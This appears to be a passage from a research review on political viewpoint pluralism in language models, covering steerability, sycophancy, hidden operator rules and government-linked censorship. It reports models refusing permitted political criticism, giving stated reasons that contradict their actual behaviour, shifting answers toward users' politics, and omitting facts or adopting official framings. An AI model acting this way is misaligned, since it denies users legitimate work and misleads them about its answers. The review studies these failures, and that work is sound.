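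Steering also does not always depend on passing the recognition test. Before any of this training, Llama-3.1 was steerable on 88% of questions but passed the recognition test on only 76%, so it could be steered on at least half of the questions where it failed the test.

In a second experiment, the researchers repeated the SFT runs on 719 political questions from Pew surveys, using the majority positions of very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans as the two poles. Before training, the model gave the liberal position by default 82% of the time, was steerable on 46% of held-out questions and passed the recognition test on 13%. One-sided training lowered steerability to 31% but raised recognition to 33%. Recognition training afterwards raised steerability to 66% and recognition to 64%, with the default rate at 90%. The repair therefore worked on real survey questions too, but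 a loss of recognition cannot explain the loss of steerability here, since recognition rose.

The repair may have another explanation. As the researchers acknowledge, the recognition and steering prompts are nearly identical apart from the task, so practice at one may simply have taught the model to pay attention to the principle in the other. The models also improved in free text, where the prompt is worded differently and offers no options, so this is less likely to be the full explanation. However, some of those models had deteriorated. On average, 87% of the twelve models' written answers were valid, but for one model only 21% were.

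The experiment's main limitation is that, by design, nothing in the fine-tuning data rewarded the model for taking up a view on request, whereas commercial post-training mixes many objectives and kinds of instruction. Each configuration was also trained only once, so the size of chance variation is unknown. The results show that one-sided training can destroy steerability, but not how much of it ordinary post-training removes.

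### Inferring a perspective from examples

Sorensen and colleagues provide evidence about ordinary post-training in *Spectrum Tuning* (2025), using the same Gemma, Qwen and Llama models as in their comparison with survey data. They compiled the Spectrum Suite, more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources that require a model to adjust its predictions to new information. In many of the tasks, the model is given a short description and several answers by one person, then predicts that person's next answer. Their test therefore measures whether a model can work out a perspective from examples, while Dierking and colleagues told the model which perspective to take.

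Instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons, made no significant difference in 33 and raised it in 7, though the paper's counts add up to 75. Two of the seven improvements were in predicting which chatbot response a person would prefer, a task close to what the tuned models had trained for. The comparison favored the tuned models, since the researchers tried three prompt formats for each and kept the best result.

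Instruction tuning often reduced accuracy only slightly, but it changed the probabilities far more. On answers from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs, Gemma's accuracy fell from 42.1% to 40.4%, while its average cross-entropy loss on the person's actual answer rose from 1.50 to 4.10. The typical probability (the geometric mean) of the correct answer therefore fell from 22% to below 2%. The tuned model's best guess was right almost as often, but when it was wrong, the model gave the person's actual answer very little probability. Across the multiple-choice and other categorical tasks, loss was higher after instruction tuning in all 50 comparisons for Gemma and Qwen. Llama was less affected, with 11 comparisons worse, 11 unchanged and 3 better.

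A general decline in learning from examples would not explain this. On eight standard capability datasets in the same format, instruction tuning raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons, left it unchanged in 13 and lowered it in 2 (these counts total 23, not 24). Examples in such tasks mostly draw out an ability the model already has, whereas examples of one person's opinions have to override the model's default predictions.

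Sorensen and colleagues offer three hypotheses, which they did not test. Instruction tuning may give models expectations too strong for a few examples to override, it may focus too much on tasks with a single right answer, or it may fit models too closely to particular benchmarks. Goyal and colleagues, cited by Dierking and colleagues, found that during instruction fine-tuning, models at first relied more on prompt information that contradicted memorised facts, and later relied on it less. This is consistent with the first hypothesis. If opinions behave like facts in this respect, some instruction tuning would improve steerability and further tuning would reduce it.

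### Tests on deployed models in 2026

Commercial models follow explicit political instructions very readily. In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) tested seven commercial models in May 2026, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3. They wrote twelve personas as system prompts of 70 to 250 words, covering the economic left and right and the social libertarian and authoritarian positions at three levels of intensity. Each model answered 70 questions from a political-compass quiz ten times under each persona.

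The persona accounted for about 88% of the variation in economic scores and 93% in social scores, while differences between the models accounted for less than 3%. The first two figures are high partly because the personas were chosen to be far apart. Even so, a model that did not follow its instructions would have stood out, and none did. When the prompt explicitly allowed refusals, the models refused in only 1.19% of responses.

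These results are compatible with the near-zero steerability in the fine-tuning experiment, because the commercial models had not been trained on a single view. But they show that near-total failure to follow a requested view was not general among commercial models in 2026. The test was limited because it forced the models to pick one of five labels and measured how far their answers moved, not whether a person with the requested view would have given those answers. Stronger wording did not always help. Five of the seven models gave less left-wing economic answers under the most radical left-wing persona than under the intermediate one.

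Free-text tests come closer to what users ask for. Anthropic's evaluation of political even-handedness pairs requests from opposing viewpoints and checks whether a model answers both with equal depth, engagement and quality. A model that wrote three paragraphs against compulsory voting and a few bullet points in favour would score badly. Fortune (2025) reported scores of 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. These models date from 2025, and one of them, Claude, is Anthropic's own. According to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025), Anthropic acknowledged that there is no consensus on how to measure political bias.

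Responsiveness to the prompt can also work against a user who wants to hear another side. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) asked ten models about contentious issues while varying the user's apparent politics. Replacing a term such as "undocumented migrants" with "illegal immigrants" reversed the side a model supported in 16.9% of paired questions for open-weight models and 4.2% for closed ones. When a short biography described the user as liberal or conservative, the models moved towards that user's position, although nobody had asked them to take a side. Such a model could score well on a steering test and still mostly repeat users' own opinions to them in ordinary use.

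### When the requested view comes out as a stereotype

A model may follow an instruction and still misrepresent the people whose view it is supposed to give. Bućan and colleagues found that when they asked their models for left-wing economics, the models also gave progressive social answers, and that traditional social views tended to come with right-wing economics. These pairings are partly a fair guess, since they are common in many electorates. But when smaller follow-up tests explicitly asked for unusual combinations, such as left-wing economics with traditional social values, the models still tended towards the common pairings. People who hold such unusual combinations would be hard to represent even with a precise instruction.

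*Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models* (2026) cites earlier evidence that models sometimes replace a persona's assigned position with attitudes stereotypically associated with its demographic group. For instance, if a prompt describes a young woman who opposes compulsory voting, a model may instead argue for the view it associates with young women.

Adding demographic details may not help even when they are accurate. *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (2026) tested whether models predict a group of annotators' labels better when told the group's age and ethnicity. The overall effect on classification was very small. Predictions became worse for older African Americans, particularly with Mistral-Medium and Qwen3-32B, and the paper says this could indicate stereotyping. A drop in accuracy does not show what caused it, so this is weaker evidence than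 a direct comparison of opinions.

How the prompt conveys the group also matters. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) reports earlier findings that how a persona prompt is written greatly affects both stereotyping and agreement with human survey answers. Asking a model to consider a country's perspective also brought its responses closer to those of the country's people than writing to it in their language did.

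A group label is a poor way to request a single view, because members of a group disagree with each other. Only a minority of Hispanic Americans in the Pew survey favoured mandatory voting, although the share was higher than among white Americans. A model that always said yes when asked to answer as a Hispanic American would exaggerate this difference and misrepresent most of the group. For steerable pluralism, it is safer to state the position or value itself. When asked how a whole group would answer, the model should give a distribution of answers.

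### What to test at each checkpoint

A developer can detect a loss of steerability by running the same tests on the starting model and on checkpoints throughout post-training. The first comparison should come early, because Llama-3.1 lost most of its multiple-choice steerability within 48 updates. The table shows example tests for the topic of compulsory voting.

| Property | Example prompt | What to record |
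|---|---|---|
| Default | Should voting be compulsory? | Share of answers taking each view |
| Steering | Make the case as a committed supporter would; then as an opponent would | The result for the weaker side |
| Recognition | Which of these two essays would a supporter agree with? | Share of pairs identified correctly for both sides |
| Learning from examples | Here are ten of one person's survey answers; predict the next | Accuracy, and the probability given to the real answer |
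| Unusual combinations | Answer as a libertarian who supports compulsory voting | Whether the stated position survives |
| Unrequested shifts | The neutral question, after the user mentions a party | Change from the default |

The steering test needs both multiple-choice and free-text versions, since the two can give very different results. It should also include casually worded requests like those users write, because a model may obey a page of strict instructions but ignore a one-sentence request. Recognition prompts should differ from steering prompts in format and wording, because otherwise the same answering habit could produce both results. Some topics should be absent from the training data. For each test, recording how many responses were valid and how much probability the model gave to the permitted answers would help distinguish a model that can't answer properly from one that favors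 one view.

Automated ratings can show whether an answer supports the requested side, but people who hold the view are better judges of whether it represents them. If they reject the answers even though the model correctly identifies their position, more recognition training is unlikely to help, and the developer should look for stereotypes in the training data or rules that soften what the model may say. If recognition and steering have both declined, a short round of recognition training is an easy remedy to try. The developer should then check that the training hasn't harmed the model's default behavior or the quality of its written answers.

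## How literal compliance, operators' rules and refusals leave views out of an answer

A model that can argue for compulsory voting may still leave that argument out of an answer because of instructions from the user or from an operator, a business that builds a product on the model and writes its system prompt. Training can also leave a model in the habit of refusing or omitting things when neither the user nor the operator asked it to. Views lost through users' own instructions are the easiest to recover, because users can see those instructions.

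### What a user's wording removes

Each of these prompts asks about compulsory voting, and a literal answer to each leaves something out.

| Prompt | Literal answer | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Should voting be compulsory? Answer yes or no. | "No." | The case in favour, the compromise of compulsory registration, and the reasons for the answer |
| Why is compulsory voting an attack on freedom? | A list of ways in which it is | The supporters' reply that it is a small duty, like jury service |
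| I'm a libertarian. Should voting be compulsory? | "No, because the state has no business..." | The arguments this user is least likely to have met |

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* that models gave substantively different answers to a political questionnaire when the prompt did not force them to pick an option, and different answers again when they could write freely. A later project, IssueBench, uses 2.49 million realistic requests for help with writing instead. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* cites IssueBench's finding that biases on particular issues are common and persistent, so removing the forced choice does not eliminate bias.

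The Oversight Board, an independent body that rules on Meta's content decisions, provides newer evidence on forced choices in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). In March 2026 it asked ten commercial models, among other things, whether a given leader or government was doing a good job, deserved the user's support, or gave people good reasons to join a protest. It invited the models to share their reasoning but told them that the user needed a yes or no.

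The models declined to give a verdict 41% of the time. That figure includes answers that only set out both sides about equally, which the Board counted as refusals. Some of these may have been the best answers in the set by the standard of Overton pluralism. When models did give a verdict, most replied with a single word, although the prompt allowed a longer answer.

The one-word replies hid the models' rationales, so a user who saw only "No" could not tell whether the model was warning about arrest or approving of the government. Llama 4 Maverick never recommended supporting the authorities in countries with restrictive speech laws, but it often said there were no good reasons to protest against them. Across all the models, the rationales mentioned "risk" in 133 of the 232 responses (57%) that advised against protest in those countries, compared with 18 of 145 (12%) for countries with permissive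 laws. However, a model's stated reasoning does not reliably explain why it answered as it did.

A model can usually respect the format and still say more. "No, though supporters argue that it gives governments a stronger mandate" answers the yes-or-no question in one line.

How a model should handle a loaded premise depends on whether the premise is a factual claim or a judgement. If a user asks why every democracy has abandoned compulsory voting, the model should say that some haven't. If a user asks why compulsory voting is an attack on freedom, the premise is one side's judgement, and correcting it would mean taking the other side. The model can instead note in a clause that supporters of compulsory voting reject the premise, then give the reasons the user asked for.

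### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they appear to want to hear. On contested questions, a sycophantic model leaves out whichever view the user doesn't hold. In experiments by Macmillan-Scott and colleagues, for example, models moved towards the politics in a user's short biography.

Preference training encourages this. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that people are more likely to prefer a response that matches their views. Preference optimisation can then amplify even a modest preference for agreement, as it does with a majority view.

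A test that pools all conversations can miss this loss. Suppose 20% of users support compulsory voting and 80% oppose it, every user makes their view clear, and the model agrees with everyone. The model then supports compulsory voting in 20% of its answers, so the Jensen-Shannon distance between its answers and users' opinions is zero, even though no user has heard an opinion they didn't already hold. The test for unrequested shifts described earlier would catch this.

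### When literal compliance is right

A user who asks for a one-sided essay in favour of compulsory voting should get one. Debaters, speechwriters and people trying to understand their opponents need such texts, and they know the other side is missing because they asked for a one-sided text. Similarly, a protest flyer would be useless if it included the government's case. The Oversight Board applied the same standard when it asked models for protest flyers and satirical limericks, and it counted a neutral or flattering flyer as a refusal.

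A user's request for one-sided text does not justify inventing facts, and it applies only to that text. If the same user later asks whether voting should be compulsory, the earlier request is no reason to keep arguing one side. A request for a short answer is much weaker evidence than a request for advocacy that the user wants a single view, because people ask for a yes or no when they are in a hurry or have a form to fill in.

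### Operators' rules that users cannot see

In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, found a line in its system prompt telling it to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said publicly that an employee had added the line without asking for confirmation and that the company had reversed the change. By his account, nobody in charge had decided to exclude the claim, but Grok still left the sources out. Users can't tell from an answer alone whether a chatbot ignored some sources or found none.

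Later changes to Grok added views instead of removing them. In May 2025 it began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, which xAI blamed on an unauthorised change to the prompt. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) instead treats the episode as deliberate promotion of Musk's politics. It also reports that an instruction to be more "politically incorrect" was among the changes that led Grok to praise Hitler and produce antisemitic replies. An instruction in a system prompt can change answers that its writer did not have in mind.

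Operators often have good reasons to narrow what a model discusses. A bank's customer service assistant that won't talk about compulsory voting does little harm, because it tells users the topic is off limits and they can ask elsewhere. Hidden rules about which claims or sources the model should use are much worse, because users who get an answer have no cue to look further.

An auditor with access to the underlying model can ask it each question many times with and without the operator's prompt, and attribute any consistent difference to the prompt. Someone with only the finished product can't make that comparison, and studies of the underlying models can't replace it. The Oversight Board, for example, used its own short system prompt and switched off the cloud providers' optional filters, so its results describe what the models learned in training, not what users of any particular app would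 see.

### Refusing to criticise some governments

The Oversight Board tested whether models apply national speech laws outside the countries that passed them. It chose five places that actively punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no laws against it or rarely enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). In each place it picked four targets: a named leader, an office, an institution or ruling party, and the government in general. It sent ten models seven prompts about each target and repeated each prompt five times, for a total of 14,000 requests, of which 476 failed for technical reasons. The requests were in English and came from Australia, where the restrictive laws do not apply.

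Models refused 14% of requests for a critical flyer or limerick about the permissive places and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. In the Board's statistical model, which allows for differences between models, places and targets, the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times as high for the restrictive places. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 2.8 to 27, largely because each group has only five places.

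The average hides big differences between models. These are the refusal rates that the Board gives for eight of the ten.

| Model | Permissive places | Restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |

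Developers have since replaced several of these models, so the numbers reflect early 2026. But the gap was avoidable, since two models wrote everything the Board asked for and a third refused at nearly the same rate for both groups.

Speech laws only partly explain the refusals. Taiwan protects free speech, but it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of the requests about Taiwan and 7.5% of those about the other four permissive places. Turkey prosecutes critics, yet Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote every flyer against President Erdoğan that the Board requested. The models may have learned which subjects people treat as delicate, and those subjects only partly overlap with the places that have restrictive laws. They may also have refused because the user could face arrest. The Board says it cannot determine the cause.

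A model's own explanation does not establish why it refused, either. Claude Sonnet 4.5 turned down four of five requests for a flyer against Erdoğan, once saying that it would not make such material about any political figure in any country. But it wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles.

Models refused 94% of the requests involving violence for the permissive places and 92% for the restrictive ones, as expected from a safety rule that applies to everyone. Refusing to criticise Xi Jinping while agreeing to criticise Trump does not look like the result of such a rule. However, equal treatment is only a partial test, because a model that refused to criticise any government would pass it.

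### Refusal, omission and official framing in Chinese and other models

Pan and Xu compared four models from China with five from the United States. They asked each model 145 questions about Chinese politics, generally in 100 separate conversations. The questions came from events that China had censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually.

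When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8%. Seven of the nine models date from 2023, so the comparison is weak evidence about most systems now in use.

Pan and Xu tested several innocent explanations. All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models, which suggests that Chinese text in the training data was not the main cause. The gap between Chinese and American models mostly closed on the 30 less sensitive questions, where the Chinese models should also have done badly if they were simply less capable or built for a different market. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model released before the 2023 rules took effect, refused least, though this may be because it came out of a university.

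Refusals are easy to count, but an answer can also leave out a view without refusing. Pan and Xu describe one reply about internet controls that didn't mention the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites, and said that the government manages the internet lawfully to keep it clean. The reply both left out a relevant fact and adopted the government's framing. Another model said that Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, was a Japanese scientist. Such fabrications may be a way of avoiding the subject, or ordinary errors by a model with little information about it.

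The Chinese and American models differed less consistently in their rates of completely inaccurate answers than in their refusals. DeepSeek's rate was about 22%, but BaiChuan and ChatGLM, at 8.3%, were within the American models' range of 6% to 10%. The automatic scoring agreed with human judges only 83% of the time, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* covers more countries. The researchers, at Ghent University, sent 14 models the request "Tell me about", followed by a name, for 2,371 political figures. They used whichever of the UN's six official languages each model supported and collected 156,486 responses. They count both refusals and omissions as censorship, whether or not anyone intended them.

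Only 3.3% of the responses were refusals. The researchers attribute the low figure to their open-ended prompts, since political questionnaires produce far more refusals. Models tended to refuse more often when requests were about people from their own country or in its language. DeepSeek refused 5.8% of requests about people born in China and at most 1.3% for any other region. The Russian model GigaChat refused 33.5% of requests in Russian but 7.5% in English. Gemini, with its default safety filters on, refused 8% of requests about Americans and 0.9% about Chinese figures.

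The form of a refusal gives some clue to its source. An error message or a stock sentence repeated across unrelated questions suggests a separate filter, while a refusal worded differently each time more likely comes from the model's training. Nearly all of GigaChat's refusals were stock sentences, while all of Qwen's varied in wording. Some of Qwen's refusals stated only that it had no information about the person.

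Omissions are harder to detect because someone has to decide what a complete answer would contain. The Ghent researchers used agreement between models as the standard. A second language model checked whether each description credited the person with things such as advances in human rights or accused them of things such as war crimes. If at least 80% of the models mentioned a point, the researchers counted it as an omission by the others.

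This rule can catch a model that differs from its peers, but it misses any omission shared by three or more of the 14 models. That matters for the question they were asking, because three of the models are Chinese. If all three left out the same accusation and the other eleven included it, 79% of the models would mention it, just under the threshold, and the method would record no omission.

The results on omission are weak. Baidu's Wenxiaoyan never refused a request about a Chinese figure, but in English it left out agreed accusations of crimes for three of nine (33%). This could suggest that it omits information where other models refuse, but the sample is small, and Wenxiaoyan also had high omission rates for other regions. Its answers were short too, and short answers leave things out whatever the subject.

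Both of these checks can miss official framing, because the model answers at length and may include every agreed fact. Comparing a model's answers about different countries detects it better. In the Oversight Board's study, DeepSeek-V3.2 gave the Chinese authorities a favourable verdict in all 60 of its answers about them. DeepSeek-R1 gave the authorities a favourable verdict in 84% of its answers about China but only 2% about Turkey, so a general tendency to favour governments cannot explain its verdicts on China.

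The table sets out how an auditor can look for each problem and what commonly goes wrong.

| What happens | How to detect it | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Look for refusal phrases, or train a classifier on answers that people have labelled | Counting balanced answers or honest ignorance as refusals |
| Omission | Check answers against a list of points that a complete answer would contain | Taking the list from models that share the same gap |
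| Official framing | Ask the same question about several governments and compare the verdicts | Mistaking a warning about safety for approval |

For contested questions, the list of points should come from people who hold the views concerned. Opponents of compulsory voting might well leave out the best argument for it if they wrote the list.

### The censor's toolkit

Wang and Göksel argued that the same methods can remove instructions for building a bomb or criticism of a president. Ball and Hackemann take up this argument and go through the methods stage by stage, asking what each would require of a censor.

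- Filtering the pretraining data takes enormous computing power and access to the whole training process, but the effect is deep. A model cannot volunteer what it never learned.
- Post-training costs less. A developer can choose sympathetic raters or rewrite the principles that guide automated ratings. The changes last, though later training can undo them.
- System prompts and output filters are cheap and take effect at once. They leave the model's knowledge untouched, and the operator can withdraw them just as quickly.

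Their evidence that this is already happening comes mostly from China. According to press reports they cite, the regulator has developers prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must refuse. About half of the prompts to be refused concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. This refusal dataset has the same form as one a safety team would use.

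One country's internet censorship can also affect models built elsewhere, even if nobody at the companies building them intends it. Ball and Hackemann, like the Ghent researchers, cite a 2024 study by Ahmed and Knockel, which found that Western models avoid topics banned in China when users write in Simplified Chinese, the script used on the mainland. The study did not find this effect in Traditional Chinese, the script used in Taiwan and Hong Kong.

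Ball and Hackemann do not conclude that alignment research should stop. They acknowledge the main reply to their argument, which is that badly aligned chatbots have been linked to suicides and that criminals and terrorists could use models more easily without safeguards. They also consider two opposing views. A libertarian may say that adults should decide for themselves what to read and write, and that nobody expects Microsoft to inspect every document typed in Word. A sceptic may say that the danger is exaggerated, because a government that wants to censor AI can ban foreign models, and because courts in democracies are an obstacle to censorship.

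Preventing serious harm justifies some restrictions, but not every restriction the tools can impose. Instructions for a weapon give someone the means to hurt people, while an argument for or against compulsory voting or a limerick about a king does not. Ball and Hackemann reject restrictions that violate internationally recognised human rights, or that serve a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can neither see nor contest the restrictions. Hard cases remain, especially hate speech, and Ball and Hackemann admit that people from different societies will judge such cases differently.

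The sceptic's point about bans is weaker than it looks, because people can see a ban and know that they are missing something. Pan and Xu point out that suppression is harder to notice when a model replies with an apology, an excuse or a false statement. They think this does most harm to people who know little about a subject and ask in good faith.

### What governments demand

China regulates political content directly. The 2023 rules that Pan and Xu describe demand "core socialist values" and security assessments, and forbid content that incites subversion, endangers national security or harms the nation's image. Services able to shape public opinion must also register their algorithms with the regulator, and 238 did so in 2024. From April to July 2025 the regulator ran a campaign against the misuse of AI, and it said companies improved their blocking of politically sensitive content during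 that time.

The United States has addressed this through government purchasing and consumer protection. Executive Order 14319 barred federal agencies from buying models that put ideological agendas ahead of accuracy. A second order, in December 2025, directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain how the law it enforces against deceptive business practices applies to AI. The FTC issued a proposed policy statement on 1 July 2026.

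FTC (2026) argues that AI companies lead consumers to expect accurate and objective answers, so a company that secretly steers its model towards an ideological goal deceives them. It also argues that federal law can override state laws that require such steering, and gives Colorado's AI act as an example. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* objects that the original Colorado law required protection against algorithmic discrimination and did not expressly require ideological bias. Colorado has since replaced that law.

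The FTC's proposal is narrower than its title suggests. Mondaq's *The FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement Concerning The Suppression Of Accuracy* (2026) explains that it is not a binding rule and does not cover errors that come only from the limits of the technology. Companies may still block content that the First Amendment clearly does not protect, or set limits to prevent cyberattacks. A company can also avoid liability by telling users what its model is designed to do, but Mondaq's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement On AI Accuracy* (2026) adds that a line buried in the terms of service may not be enough.

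A standard of accuracy covers only part of the problem of viewpoint suppression. It applies to a false statement about Liu Xiaobo, but it is little help in deciding whether a model should favour compulsory voting, because neither answer is the accurate one. The theory of secret steering hardly applies when a view has vanished because of unbalanced training data, without anyone intending it.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, opposes the whole approach. In its comment to the FTC, EFF (2026) argued that the proposal violates the First Amendment and exceeds the agency's authority. It also argued, on technical grounds, that every model reflects choices at every stage, so developers have no unaltered version to return to. The earlier evidence on how much the choice of training data matters supports this. In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy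 Proposal*, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) make the political objection that government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. The EFF also fears that the proposal's vague wording would let officials pressure companies informally. A company under such pressure might drop lawful views without being ordered to.

Enforcement would face the same difficulty as the studies of refusals and omissions. According to PYMNTS's *The FTC Is Coming for AI’s Honesty Problem*, the FTC has no test for telling deliberate distortion from an honest mistake, and models already vary from one answer to the next. Comments on the proposed statement closed on 31 July 2026. By early September the FTC had not adopted a final version or said when it might, and DiResta's *The Federal Trade Commission's Current Approach to AI Regulation* still describes the statement as proposed.

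The Oversight Board asks companies to publish government requests that affect a model's output, and to tell users when a law, a company policy or official pressure has shaped or blocked an answer, naming the country and the restriction. Neither step requires agreement about what is true. The notices to users would have to come from the developer's records, because a model's account of why it refused may be wrong. They would cover only the restrictions the developer knows about, so testing would still be needed to find views that disappeared unnoticed during training.

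## Deciding between a range of views, a requested view and a population's mix

A test can show that a view is missing only after someone has decided which views the model should give. On compulsory voting, for example, a developer might want the model to give every user the full range of opinion, the side the user asked for, or an answer sampled in proportion to public opinion. The right choice depends mostly on what people will use the answer for, although some critics reject all of these options.

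### What the arguments for pluralism support

Sorensen and colleagues give several arguments for pluralism, which support different kinds of model. One is that people with different purposes and values need to customise a model within the limits its developer sets. This is a good argument for steerable pluralism, but not for any particular default response. A model could oppose compulsory voting by default and still meet this need, as long as it argued the other side on request. They also argue that a general-purpose system needs evaluation against many objectives and many kinds of user. That is a reason to measure more than average approval, but it doesn't establish how the model should behave.

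Their technical argument is that preference training fits the average rater and discards informative disagreement. Ali, Zhao and colleagues, in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, tested this with 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who rated responses to gender-related prompts for toxicity, helpfulness and three other qualities. In 85.3% of cases, raters did not all give the same response the same score. This is a low bar for disagreement, since each response had about three raters and a one-point difference on a five-point scale counted.

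The researchers then fine-tuned models on the toxicity ratings. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than keeping only the majority's. Some of that gain may come from having roughly three times as many ratings to train on. Toxicity is also a single target, so the result suggests that disagreement is useful in training but does not show that the models represented more views. Sorting the raters into groups would not remove the disagreement either. Agreement on toxicity among raters of the same gender, ethnicity or political leaning was between 0.33 and 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

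Sorensen and colleagues also call pluralism a value in itself, and cite political thinkers such as Tocqueville, Isaiah Berlin and John Rawls. This argument will not persuade people who reject that tradition, and a pluralistic chatbot is not neutral in a society that wants its institutions to uphold one religion. A more modest defence may persuade more people, because even those who are sure their side is right can want both sides to be treated fairly by a system their opponents also use.

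Finally, they argue that exposure to diverse ideas improves deliberation, and that unfairness grows when many decision makers rely on the same system. The first argument favours Overton pluralism, because a person has to see several ideas to compare them. A distributionally pluralistic model shows each user only one idea, but it does avoid giving millions of people the same answer.

### Whether a one-sided assistant changes its users' opinions

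This choice matters more if chatbots change what people think. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, an essay published by the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, describes an experiment that Yujin Potter and colleagues ran in early 2024. People talked about politics with several language models told to include their "own subjective thoughts" but not to persuade anyone. Afterwards, people of all political orientations were up to two percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden.

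Stray points out that this is more than Donald Trump's winning margin in the 2024 popular vote. The comparison assumes that everyone has such conversations and that the effect lasts until polling day. The models were also invited to give opinions, so the figure may not apply to an assistant that sets out both sides. Still, the result is evidence that a model can move its users in one direction without being told to.

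Developers should judge a model by what it presents and treat a consistent shift in users' opinions as a reason to investigate, since a shift does not by itself show that the model did anything wrong. Stray considers training a model to have no effect on how people intend to vote, by penalizing any shift. Such a model would learn to hide good arguments, or even to lie, whenever the truth might change someone's mind. A user who supports compulsory voting after learning that it raises turnout has no complaint, unless they support it because the model left out the objection from personal freedom.

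### Matching the kind of pluralism to the use

| Use | Best fit | What goes wrong with the alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Personal advice, such as whether to care for an ageing parent at home | Overton pluralism, then steerable pluralism once the user has stated their priorities | A population's mix gives each user one answer at random. Steering too early relies on guesses about the user. |
| A persuasive essay | Steerable pluralism | A full range of views weakens the case. A mix based on US opinion would oppose compulsory voting about four times in five, whichever side the user wanted. |
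| A survey pilot, in which a model stands in for respondents to try out a questionnaire | Distributional pluralism | Hardly any respondent answers with a balanced overview. Assigning one view to each group removes the disagreement within it. |
| Customer service | Steerable pluralism, limited to the company's policy | A range of opinions on refunds doesn't tell customers whether they will get one. With a mix, customers with identical claims get different answers. |
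| A citizens' assembly, in which members of the public study an issue and make recommendations | Overton pluralism for the shared briefing | Requested views may only confirm what members already think. A mix gives members different briefings. |

Some of these uses need more than one kind of pluralism. Members of an assembly might ask a steerable model to attack their draft recommendation as a committed opponent would. They may also want to know how the wider public's views are split, but a real poll is better for that than a simulated one, and neither should replace the members' own votes. Customer service needs very little pluralism of any kind. Sorensen and colleagues accept that random variation is unwelcome when a developer needs tight control over a model's behaviour.

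Developers of advice tools have less research to draw on than developers of survey tools. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, reviewed 70 works and found 29 that specified both a kind of pluralism and the people whose opinions would define success. Only four of the 29 dealt with Overton pluralism.

### Why a calibrated model can be a bad adviser

Suppose 5% of people would advise someone caring for an ageing parent to give up their job at once. A model calibrated to the population would give that advice to one in twenty such users. Those users would see a single confident recommendation, with no sign that 95% of people would have said something else. The model would have picked it at random, regardless of their savings, their job or their parent's health.

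The cost is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose that care at home suits 80% of families and a care home suits the other 20%, that public opinion divides in the same proportions, and that the model has no information about the family. If it always recommends care at home, it gives suitable advice to 80% of families. If it recommends each option as often as the public does, it gives suitable advice to

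0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%

of them. A user who asked the calibrated model twice would get contradictory recommendations 32% of the time.

The mix's one advantage is that families best suited to a care home sometimes get the right advice, whereas a model that always recommends care at home never gives it to them. But four in five of these families still get the wrong advice, and so does one in five of the families who should choose care at home. A response that explains which circumstances favour each option could help nearly everyone, as long as users can recognise their own situation in it.

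The same goes for any use in which one person acts on one answer. Wu and Bodhwani write that calibration to a population does not guarantee an appropriate response for a particular user. They add that a model that accurately predicts one user's preferences may still leave out much of what other people think.

### Why the full range and the population's mix conflict

A developer has to choose between Overton and distributional pluralism for a given prompt, because people seldom answer a question with a balanced survey of opinion. Training a model towards one kind moves it away from the other, which fits Lake and colleagues' finding that post-training made Llama 2's responses broader but less varied.

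Overton and distributional pluralism also treat unpopular and harmful views differently. If 5% of people hold a reasonable view, Overton pluralism includes it in every response, while distributional pluralism includes it in one response out of twenty. If 10% hold a view that the developer considers harmful, Overton pluralism leaves it out, but a model calibrated to the population would express it in 10% of its answers. Sorensen and colleagues suggest limiting the distribution to reasonable answers too. If the developer removes that 10% and scales up the other answers, the model's base-2 Jensen-Shannon distance from the population is 0.23. The filter may be justified, but the developer should not then describe the model as calibrated to that population.

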